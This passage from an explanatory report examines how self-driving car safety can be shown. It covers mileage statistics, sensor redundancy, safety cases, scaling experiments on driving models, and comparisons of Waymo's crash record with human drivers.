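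This is the least demanding version of the test because it assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If the car is truly 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet must drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion to have an 80% chance. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rest on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for the 5-billion-mile figure, since Kalra and Paddock's calculation implies about 43 deaths over that distance, enough for the approximation to work reasonably well. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the approximation, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

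More frequent events are easier to study. By the same methods, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show an injury rate no worse than the human one, and 161 million miles would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement. For reported crashes of all kinds, the figures are 1.6 million and 65 million. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are therefore enough for useful conclusions about injuries, but not about deaths. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Taken at face value, the 380,000 unsupervised miles that Tesla reported in July without a "notable" incident would show only that such incidents happen less than about once in 127,000 miles.

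The assumption that all miles are alike is also a problem. A car on slow city streets has to be compared with human drivers on slow city streets, and human driving itself changes over time. The car's software changes too. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that changing a single line of planning code might introduce a failure that was absent from all the earlier miles, so testing would have to start again. In practice, the earlier miles still provide some evidence if the new version resembles the old one, but statistics alone can't establish how much.

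Simulated miles also cannot simply replace real ones, because a simulator that is accurate for one version of a driving system may not be accurate for the next. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one version's crash rate perfectly. A new version then makes an odd manoeuvre, once in a hundred million cases, that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator has never had to model how people react to that manoeuvre, it may miss the crash.

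### Redundancy and shared causes

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot drive their way to safety before release and need other methods. Engineers in other fields have long had one: they build a very reliable system from several moderately reliable parts, and test the parts. If two sensors each miss one object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same object only once in a million:

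0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

A company can check a miss rate of one in 1,000 in an afternoon. It could not easily check one in a million directly.

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued against pure end-to-end systems. Both worked at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems and had a commercial interest in the answer. They showed that a tester needs on the order of 1/ε examples to tell a system that fails at rate ε from one that fails twice as often. A tester who can check only the final steering command can't avoid this requirement, but one who can test the system's parts separately sometimes can. For example, a car hits another vehicle only if that vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector also misses it. Testers can measure the detector's miss rate on every vehicle in view, including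 hundreds parked harmlessly at the roadside, and multiply it by the rate at which vehicles are in dangerous positions.

The shortcut works only if vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than others. They are usually easier to detect because they are close. But a truck's side faces approaching traffic mainly when the truck is across the road. Miller describes fatal crashes in 2016 and 2019 in which Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white trucks that the vision system had failed to detect against a bright sky. In those crashes, the trucks' position across the road made them both dangerous and hard to detect.

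A small amount of such overlap does great damage to the arithmetic. Suppose that 1% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as a splash of mud across the roof. The chance that both miss an object becomes

0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 90,000, eleven times worse than before. Better sensors help less than one would expect. If each missed only one object in 10,000 and the shared portion stayed at 1%, both would miss about one in a million, not one in 100 million. Nearly all the remaining risk would come from the shared cause.

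This is the best theoretical reason for combining cameras with lidar and radar, since sensors that work by different physics have fewer causes of failure in common. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argue that the errors differ, because the camera misses real objects while the lidar detects objects that aren't there, which makes the car slow down. Miller notes that rain and snow can also block a lidar's pulses, so lidar can miss real objects too. In bad weather, radar's failures are more independent of the camera's than lidar's are.

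Mobileye's 2017 proposal depends heavily on its sensing subsystems making independent errors. The car plans its driving by formal rules about safe distances and right of way, which provably prevent collisions if all road users follow them. Sensing errors are still possible, so three separately built subsystems vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If their errors are nearly independent, validating them takes about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, compared with a billion hours for testing the whole system. But a subsystem of the required quality makes roughly one dangerous error in 100,000 hours, so the test can't show how often two of them err together. If they shared even 1% of their errors, each would have to be about a hundred times more reliable, and the amount of testing would increase in proportion.

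The multiplication also applies only to parts that make decisions separately. Waymo uses diverse sensors, but one encoder merges their readings, and a flaw in that encoder could undo the benefit of the diversity. Miller describes a Mobileye robotaxi design that fits the theory better, in which the car can drive safely on cameras alone or on lidar and radar alone. Tesla's two chips fit the theory worst because they run copies of the same network.

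Building a system from separate parts may reduce the training data it needs by less than the 2016 argument suggests. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that reason in steps. The amount of training data these models need does not grow with the number of steps if the data show the correct intermediate steps, and it grows at most in proportion if the data show only final answers. Driving is a different problem, but the result suggests that the benefit comes from supervising intermediate steps, which is also possible in a network trained end to end. Tesla supervises its network this way through auxiliary outputs such as vehicle positions.

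### Safety cases

Neither mileage nor redundancy alone can show that a self-driving car is safe, so the evidence has to be combined in a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a company might claim that its car will not hit pedestrians at unlit crossings. It would support this with narrower claims that the car detects a person in dark clothing at 80 metres, can stop within 50 metres from its permitted speed, and stays off such roads in heavy fog. Each narrower claim needs its own tests. A reviewer can then look for gaps, including shared causes of failure that would make it invalid to multiply the failure probabilities of redundant systems.

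The main standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* called it the car industry's first standard dedicated to fully autonomous vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the standard now covered trucks. Its criteria concern the quality of the argument and do not prescribe a technology, so a camera-only car with a single network could in principle meet them.

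UL Standards & Engagement explains that UL 4600 sets no pass mark, no road test and no acceptable level of risk. The standard's scope text, which GlobalSpec reproduces, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a developer's own staff may carry out the assessment, and the company need not show the safety case to anyone outside. A good safety case can reveal a hazard before it hurts someone, which crash statistics never can. But it may omit a hazard that nobody imagined, and outsiders who can't read it have to rely on the crash record.

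### Predictions that evidence can test

If Waymo crashes less often than Tesla in 2026, that would support engineered assurance, but it would also fit Sutton's view, which expects built-in knowledge to help at first. The trend over time is more informative, because Sutton's view implies that Waymo's gains will eventually level off while Tesla's continue. It doesn't say when, so its supporters can always respond to contrary results by saying that more time is needed.

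Crashes in glare, fog and darkness offer a sharper test. If they fall as fast as Tesla's other crashes when its networks grow, the cameras needed better training. If they persist while the others fall, poor visibility is a shared cause that training cannot remove. Cost is becoming a weaker test because lidar is now much cheaper. By Miller's figures, an early automotive unit cost more than $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 the same manufacturer's units cost about $500 at production volumes.

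| | Fleet-data scaling | Constrained deployment with engineered assurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash rates** | The driverless crash rate keeps falling as data and networks grow, and eventually drops below the engineered system's | The rate is low from the first driverless miles in each new area and stays low as the service grows |
| **Speed of expansion** | A slow start, then many cities in quick succession with the same software | City by city, at a pace that checking sets, with less work for each new city |
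| **Cost** | Cheap cars and little extra cost per city, but heavy spending on training | Dearer cars, plus mapping and checking for each city; both costs fall with volume |
| **Type of failure** | Scattered errors in rare situations, which further training steadily removes | More needless stops and fewer dangerous errors; the serious ones come from shared causes or hazards that nobody foresaw |

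## Offline experiments on larger driving models

Offline experiments can test Sutton's bitter lesson more cleanly than crash records, because researchers can vary a network's size or the amount of recorded driving it trains on while holding everything else fixed. The largest study of this kind comes from Waymo, the company usually associated with engineered constraint.

### Waymo's scaling study

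*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles, all by Waymo's human safety drivers. The models received the recent movements of nearby road users, the state of the traffic lights and a line drawing of the road, rather than camera images. From these they predicted how eight road users, including the car itself, would move over the next 11 seconds. The team trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, using seven amounts of computing power, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest.

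They measured error by a quantity called loss, which is high when a model gave a low probability to what the road users actually did. The lowest loss L that they could reach with computing power C followed the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where a and b are fitted numbers, b is negative, and L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never crosses. Without the floor, this is a power law.

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, found that the error in a planned path was proportional to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of training clips. Doubling the data therefore cuts the error by 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times the data. If a model trained on 100,000 clips had an error of one metre, it would need 4 million clips to reduce the error to 50 centimetres and 160 million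 to reduce it to 25.

Baniodeh and colleagues also estimated how to divide a computing budget, C, between model size and training data. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44, so a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. At any budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. The team suspects this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many examples to learn less common manoeuvres. This supports Tesla's emphasis on data, though the team suggests that better sampling might also help.

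The team then tested the models in closed-loop simulation, where some of the other road users reacted to the car and others replayed a recording. A 30-second run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of compute to establish a power law for these failures. The failure count also includes differences in progress that may be harmless, so it doesn't show how quickly collisions alone declined.

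Models trained only on the other road users in the recordings needed three to five times as many miles to predict the Waymo car's own path equally well. A company can therefore learn a good deal from traffic that its fleet only observes, although all these observations came from Waymo's own cars and sensors.

Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concluded that more data and computing power can improve driving, as they have improved language models. A year later, Thirumalai told Axios that safe deployment takes more than better AI. The two claims are compatible, because failures can become steadily rarer and still be too common for a company to remove the driver.

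### EMMA, a camera-only model from Waymo

Waymo had already built a research model whose inputs were more like Tesla's than like those of its own taxis. The model used cameras but no lidar, radar or HD map. *EMMA* (Hwang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) started from a small version of Gemini. It took images from cameras around the car, along with the car's recent path and an instruction such as "turn left", both written as text, and it produced the car's future positions as text too.

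The best version of EMMA had an error of 0.54 metres over five seconds on Waymo's internal planning test, against 0.63 metres for the strongest earlier model, which relied on lidar-based labels and a detailed road layout. Hwang and colleagues pre-trained the best version on about 203,000 hours of driving and had it write out its reasoning before planning. They also trained EMMA on samples of 3% to 100% of that dataset, and its performance was still improving at the full size.

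The EMMA paper acknowledges several reasons the model was not ready for a car. EMMA could not combine camera images with lidar or radar, which limited its spatial reasoning, and it considered at most four frames at a time. The reasons it gave for its driving decisions might not match the path it chose. It also needed much more computing power than conventional models. Even a version stripped down for speed ran at only three frames a second, so a car at 30 miles an hour would travel about 4.5 metres between frames. Closed-loop tests would have required a computationally demanding simulation of every camera image, so EMMA's planning results are open-loop.

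### Why open-loop scores can mislead

In an open-loop test, a model proposes a path for a recorded scene, and researchers measure how far that path lies from the one the human driver took. The proposed path has no effect on what happens next. If the driver steered around a parked van, a model that would have stopped safely behind it gets a large error, while one that would have followed almost the same path but clipped the van's mirror gets a tiny one. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that such tests can't measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them.

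A model can do well on the public nuScenes benchmark without camera images. EMMA's average error there was 0.32 metres, and the error of Ego-MLP, a small network that receives data on the car's motion but no images, was 0.35 metres. When Hwang and colleagues trained EMMA without Gemini's prior knowledge, its error was 0.37 metres, worse than Ego-MLP's. Most cars keep moving in much the same way over three seconds, and *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a car's current speed, acceleration and rate of turn largely determine the paths that models predict on this benchmark.

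*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared published scores for different driving models. Among seven of them, distance from the human path poorly predicted the closed-loop score, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (−1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a higher score). The model that stayed closest to the human path had the second-worst closed-loop score. NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark that checks for collisions and for leaving the road, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 among eight models. But the model with the best NAVSIM collision score came fifth in closed-loop simulation, where it lost points for driving too slowly, so closed-loop scores don't measure safety alone.

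Waymo compared larger and smaller versions of one design, which is why it found open-loop and closed-loop results improving together. Wang and colleagues note that this relationship does not hold across different designs. A lower prediction error is good evidence that a company's new model drives better than its old one, but not that it drives better than a competitor's.

### When more data stops helping

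Other developers have had less encouraging closed-loop results. Naumann, Gu and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia trained a simple camera-based model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving for *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its open-loop error kept falling as the training data increased. But in simulated highway driving with little traffic, the distance it covered before leaving the road stopped improving after 256 hours of data, at about one kilometre. Naumann and colleagues partly blame pure imitation, which gives a model little practice at recovering from mistakes. Differences between simulated and real images may also have contributed, although altering the training images to reduce those differences didn't help.

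Even the open-loop gains were requiring more and more data. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. The estimates rise so steeply because the fitted curve flattens toward a minimum error. At 8,192 hours the error was only about 7% above that minimum, so no amount of data could have improved that model by 10%. But a model with a larger image network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so much of the apparent limit came from the small model rather than from driving itself.

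The effect of more training data also depends on the type of model. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared a planner that outputs a single path with a diffusion planner, which forms a path by gradually refining random noise and can represent several good options. In closed-loop tests, the single-path planner's gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving up to the largest dataset. Because results can differ this much between models, a plateau in one study is weak evidence of a general limit.

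The choice of data can matter more than the amount. Zheng and colleagues found that closed-loop safety improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. They then kept a training set at 2 million clips but raised the number showing one badly handled type of scene from about 5,000 to 22,000, and the error on those scenes fell by a third. By their overall power law, cutting the average error that much would take about eight times as much data, or 14 million more clips. This supports Liu and Feng's argument that a fleet's value is limited by how well its data is selected.

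Zheng and colleagues also found a result that favours scale. They withheld two types of scene from training, including steering around an obstacle at highway speed. When trained on 50,000 clips, the model did worse on these scenes than on similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million clips, the gap was much smaller, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on familiar scenes. It had apparently combined what it learned from fast driving with what it learned from avoiding obstacles at low speed.

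Recent work with much larger models is just as mixed. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia trained a model with half a billion parameters on 100,000 to 2 million clips. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 clips cut its error by 13%, but a further increase to 2 million cut it by less than 1%. Nvidia kept the number of training steps fixed, so the model may not have fully used the largest set. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) tested Nvidia's next generation of models at all-way stops, where drivers must remember who arrived first. Models with 8 billion parameters generally beat those with 2 billion, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained specifically on such stops far outperformed one with 34 billion.

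Scaling is most predictable for models that generate driving video. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted curves to more than 200 training runs and used them to predict, to within 3.6%, the loss of a model eight times larger than any in those runs. Such models could make better simulators, but a low loss on video doesn't show that a model can drive a car.

### Adding trial and error to imitation

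A network that only imitates people receives no explicit signal that a collision is worse than a slightly unusual path. Reinforcement learning can supply that signal. Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo and Google combined the two methods in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. In simulation, their model lost points for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge.

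On the hardest 1% of scenes, plain imitation crashed or left the road 5.8% of the time. The best imitation method, which also practised in simulation, failed 4.2% of the time, and the combined method 2.6%. Across all scenes, the combined method had no advantage, failing 2.8% of the time against 2.5% for the best imitation method. It also covered only 88% of the distance the human drivers did, while the best imitation method covered 97%, so some of its safety may have come from excessive caution. But the simulation may have exaggerated the combined method's failures. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, and in 15 of the 40 failures the team examined, one of them hit the car after it had deviated from the recorded drive.

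The experiment also tested how much the quantity of training data matters. A model trained by imitation alone failed on 9.7% of the hardest scenes when it learned from 6.4 million ordinary segments, but on only 5.8% when it learned from 400,000 difficult ones.

More recent systems take trial and error further. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8 on NAVSIM, against 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. The model had perfect information about each scene, but a version using only cameras also beat the humans, with 95.3. A system can therefore exceed the human drivers on a test without having better drivers to imitate, so a company with strong simulation may need fewer road miles than pure imitation would require. However, NAVSIM judges a single four-second path among road users who don't react, so these scores don't show that either system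 would be safer than a person over a whole trip.

### Cameras with and without other sensors

Offline tests can also isolate what extra sensors contribute, and the measured gains are mostly modest. *WZPlanner* (2026) trained one model on real roadworks with cameras alone and again with cameras and lidar. Lidar raised the score for detecting the work zone from 0.509 to 0.549, where 1 is perfect, but it did not improve the planned paths, which scored 0.990 both times. The sample was very small, with three work-zone scenarios for training and one for testing.

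Radar produced a clearer gain in *Radar2Plan* (2026), which tested four planners on the same data with different sensors. Adding radar to cameras reduced the path error of all four by 0.14 to 0.57 metres. When the planners already had cameras and lidar, radar helped only three. The gain could be smaller in actual driving, because these were open-loop tests, where knowing speed tends to improve scores, and radar measures speed directly.

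Both results suggest that extra sensors help, but neither shows how well they protect a car when its cameras fail. If lidar made no difference in 9,999 scenes but prevented a fatal crash in the 10,000th, an average over all of them would barely show the benefit. A better test would compare the same model with and without lidar on a large set of scenes chosen for glare, darkness and dirty lenses.

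### From test scenes to crash rates

The same difficulty affects every offline study of safety. At the 2013 American death rate, the 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study would include about 0.06 fatal crashes on average, so the recordings could hardly show how a model behaves just before one. Closed-loop tests can concentrate on dangerous scenes, but Zheng and colleagues used only 100. By the rule of three, a model that passed all 100 could still fail in up to 3% of similar scenes. To convert that failure rate into crashes per mile, a company would also need to know how often similar scenes occur on the road and whether simulated drivers react as real ones do.

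None of these experiments tested Tesla's models. Tesla's current network is reportedly about 85 times as large as the largest model in Waymo's study, and it works from video instead of a list of road users. Extending Waymo's curve that far would be guesswork. EMMA's inputs were similar to Tesla's, but Waymo built it on a language model and never reported its closed-loop performance. Tesla could provide much better evidence by publishing closed-loop failure rates for its own network at several sizes, with the training data held fixed.

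## Waymo's crash record

If a fleet has driven far enough, its crash record can show what offline tests can't. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles in five metropolitan areas. On its Safety Impact hub, where it publishes their record, Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The number of Waymo crashes comes from federal reports and is fairly reliable, but the number for human drivers is an estimate, and most of the dispute is about how Waymo arrives at it.

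### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the current method to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. They started from police reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, then kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways.

They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and collides with another car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with one crash in 200 miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

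The next step adjusts for where Waymo drives, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. The benchmark b is a weighted average:

b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where h is the human crash rate in one small area and w is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Imagine a city with 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 elsewhere. If people do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo does four-fifths of its driving there, its benchmark is 5.2. The release notes in Waymo (2025) show that the company added this adjustment in October 2024.

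Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. For its own cars, it counts every federal report that alleges an injury to anyone involved, regardless of fault, as long as the Waymo wasn't parked and something touched it.

The hub puts the resulting rates at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for people and 0.67 for Waymo. Over 271.3 million miles:

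people: 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023 crashes

Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182 crashes

reduction: 1 − 182/1,023 ≈ 82%

The correction for unreported crashes is the least certain part of this comparison, because it is a national estimate and reporting habits differ between cities. Without it, the human rate falls to 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56, which gives about 696 expected crashes and a reduction of 74%. The reduction is still large, but the correction matters more to some of Waymo's publicity. In September, Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, which is the difference between 1,023 and 182. Without the correction, the difference is 514. Both figures assume that a person would otherwise have driven every mile that Waymo drove.

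### Serious crashes and airbags

Waymo applies no such correction to its more severe categories. By the hub's figures, an airbag deployed in at least one vehicle in about 80 of Waymo's crashes, 82% fewer than the 437 expected. An airbag in the Waymo itself deployed in only about a sixth of these. This fits a pattern of other cars running into Waymos, since front airbags protect people in the striking car and generally do not deploy in a car hit from behind.

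For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95%. The hub reports 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where 58 were expected. Because the count is so small, a standard 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to about 99%. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity, and it marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three more cases turned out to belong in the category, the reduction would be 90%.

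Recent federal reports describe some of these crashes. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from June 2026, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona. The Machine Record also describes one from September, in which an SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes against the direction of traffic and hit a Waymo that was slowing down. The SUV's driver went to hospital in both cases. Waymo wrote these descriptions, so they give only its side, but it would be hard to blame the stopped car for the Scottsdale crash.

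### Where the reductions are largest and smallest

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers varies widely between cities, mostly because the human benchmark does. Waymo's own injury rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in all five areas, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo estimates that people have far more injury crashes on the San Francisco streets it uses, so its 90% reduction there, compared with 71% in Phoenix, does not show that it drives better in San Francisco.

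Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at junctions, compared with 404 expected of human drivers. They had 7 with pedestrians against 93 expected, and 9 with cyclists against 65. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48%, with 88 against 169 expected. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

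In a front-to-rear crash, either the Waymo hit the car ahead or the car behind hit the Waymo. The second is much more common, and a driving system can do little about some of these crashes. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, describes a Waymo that was hit from behind as it yielded to a pedestrian; police cited the other driver for following too closely. But a car that brakes needlessly is also more likely to be hit from behind. Waymo counts these crashes too, so its figures already include any harm from needless stops, though the totals don't show how many crashes those stops caused.

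Rear-end crashes may also explain why Waymo's record has hardly changed. According to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, Waymo's cars had been in 13 airbag crashes over 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of 2024, or 0.30 per million miles. By June 2026, total mileage in the two areas had roughly quadrupled and the rate was about 0.31. Earlier, Kusano and colleagues found an 85% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, based on only about three crashes.

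Waymo's crash rate has stayed low as the service has grown, as constrained deployment predicts. Waymo (2026) makes the same point about Atlanta, where its cars had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles, though human drivers would have been expected to have only about 1.2. The flat rate is only weak evidence against the idea that more driving data steadily makes a car safer. Thirteen crashes are too few to rule out a moderate improvement, the service has moved into harder places such as airports, and better software can't stop other drivers from rear-ending a Waymo.

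### The Insurance Institute's study

Waymo's employees designed the hub, so an outside check is valuable. The best one is a study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, paid for by their employer, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist of good practice for such comparisons, but the two groups' methods differ in an important way.

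Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the count for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor crashes from the robotaxi count. They began with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024, and merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, those with a person driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

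Three reviewers judged which crashes were police-reportable, disregarding the cars' expensive sensors and Waymo branding. At least two had to agree, and a "maybe" counted as a yes. Of the 159 crashes judged police-reportable, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

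Deciding which crashes were police-reportable is subjective, but only a large error would change the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 such crashes. Its driverless cars had 372 crashes of all kinds in the sample, and the researchers set aside 308 as too minor, leaving 64. To bring Waymo up to the human rate, they would need to have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308, or 45%. They also checked their decisions against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they called reportable and 16% of those they didn't.

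In the study, Waymo's cars also ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure barely includes no difference. These figures show little sign that cautious braking causes extra collisions.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / people | Difference | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes per million miles, Waymo / people | Difference |
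|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% | 3.60 / 3.48 | +3% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% | not studied | |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% | 1.28 / 4.06 | −68% |

The Institute's Austin figures, which look alarming, cover only the 555,000 driverless miles Waymo had driven there by the end of 2024. Waymo had two police-reportable crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1.9. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been almost 50% below the human rate instead of 3% above it. Waymo's hub now covers 21 million miles in Austin, which is enough for a meaningful result.

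The two sources disagree more seriously about San Francisco. Some of the gap arises because the hub counts injuries while the Institute's main figure counts all police-reportable crashes. But the human benchmarks differ greatly even for injuries alone. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is about 4.56 before the correction for unreported crashes. The Institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, because federal mileage data come in that form, whereas Waymo's cars kept roughly to San Francisco itself. Weighting by location is the better method in principle, but with a benchmark more than three times as high, much of the 90% reduction depends on the weighting. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the Institute's uncorrected benchmark, and that comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes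 but only police-reported injuries in human drivers' crashes.

Neither study perfectly matches the roads Waymo drives on with those people drive on. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the Institute's sample happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Crashes on slow streets are likely to be milder, whoever is driving. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, which suggests that Waymo does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Nobody has mileage data detailed enough to adjust for either difference.

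### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are a third kind of evidence, and they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. Over Waymo's first 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily-injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles, and Waymo's summary on the hub gives reductions of 88% for property-damage claims and 92% for bodily-injury claims.

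The second study found only nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, according to the certification company AI CERTs. If two injury claims represent a 92% reduction, human drivers would have had about 25. With so few claims, the true reduction could be as low as about 70% by chance. Waymo's staff also took part in both studies, which makes them less independent than the Institute's. The studies are still useful because claims give some indication of who was responsible. If Waymo's low crash rate came from driving in a way that caused trouble for others, some of those people would probably have made claims, and few have.

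### Objections to the comparison

All three kinds of study rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. The law offers some protection against unreported crashes, because NHTSA can investigate if reports seem to be missing. There is less protection against overstated mileage, but Waymo would need to have overstated its distance more than fivefold to cancel the hub's injury result, and about threefold to cancel the Institute's.

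Waymo's choice of which figures to display is a better reason for caution. In June 2025 the company took police-reported crashes off the hub's main page, although the numbers remained available to download. This measure was less favourable to Waymo than injury crashes. In the study at 7.1 million miles, police-reported crashes were down by 55% and injury crashes by 85%. Waymo explained that police in California record too few minor crashes for a fair comparison between places, which is plausible. It later dropped its comparison for all property damage because the 2025 change in federal reporting rules left it without a matching human figure.

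Critics also point out that an empty car has no occupants to hurt, which lowers Waymo's injury figures. Of the 64 driverless crashes in the Institute's study, 31 involved empty Waymos, and 25 of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with someone on board. If crashes involving empty cars had caused injuries as often as those involving occupied ones, the Institute's 81% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to roughly 74%, so empty seats explain a small part of the reduction. Waymo adds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes.

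Empty miles matter more for claims about the public benefit. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no one, whereas a private car always carries at least its driver. If only miles with someone on board were counted, Waymo's injury rate would almost double to about 1.3 per million miles, still about 65% below the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues point out that the benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis add enough traffic.

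Leaving freeways out of both sides of the comparison is fair, but the results therefore don't measure how safely Waymo drives on them, and its freeway mileage is still too small for a separate comparison. Crash rates also barely reflect some failures on ordinary streets, such as illegally passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing.

Whether to compare Waymo with an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is a question of values as well as statistics. Waymo replies that such people are on the road, so the average shows what would change if its cars replaced present traffic. That is a good answer for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but not for a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the Institute's president, David Harkey, who says the cars are safer than human drivers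 "on a limited scale" and adds that those drivers can be impaired or drowsy. Researchers can't yet calculate a careful driver's crash rate for these cities, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. But if careful drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

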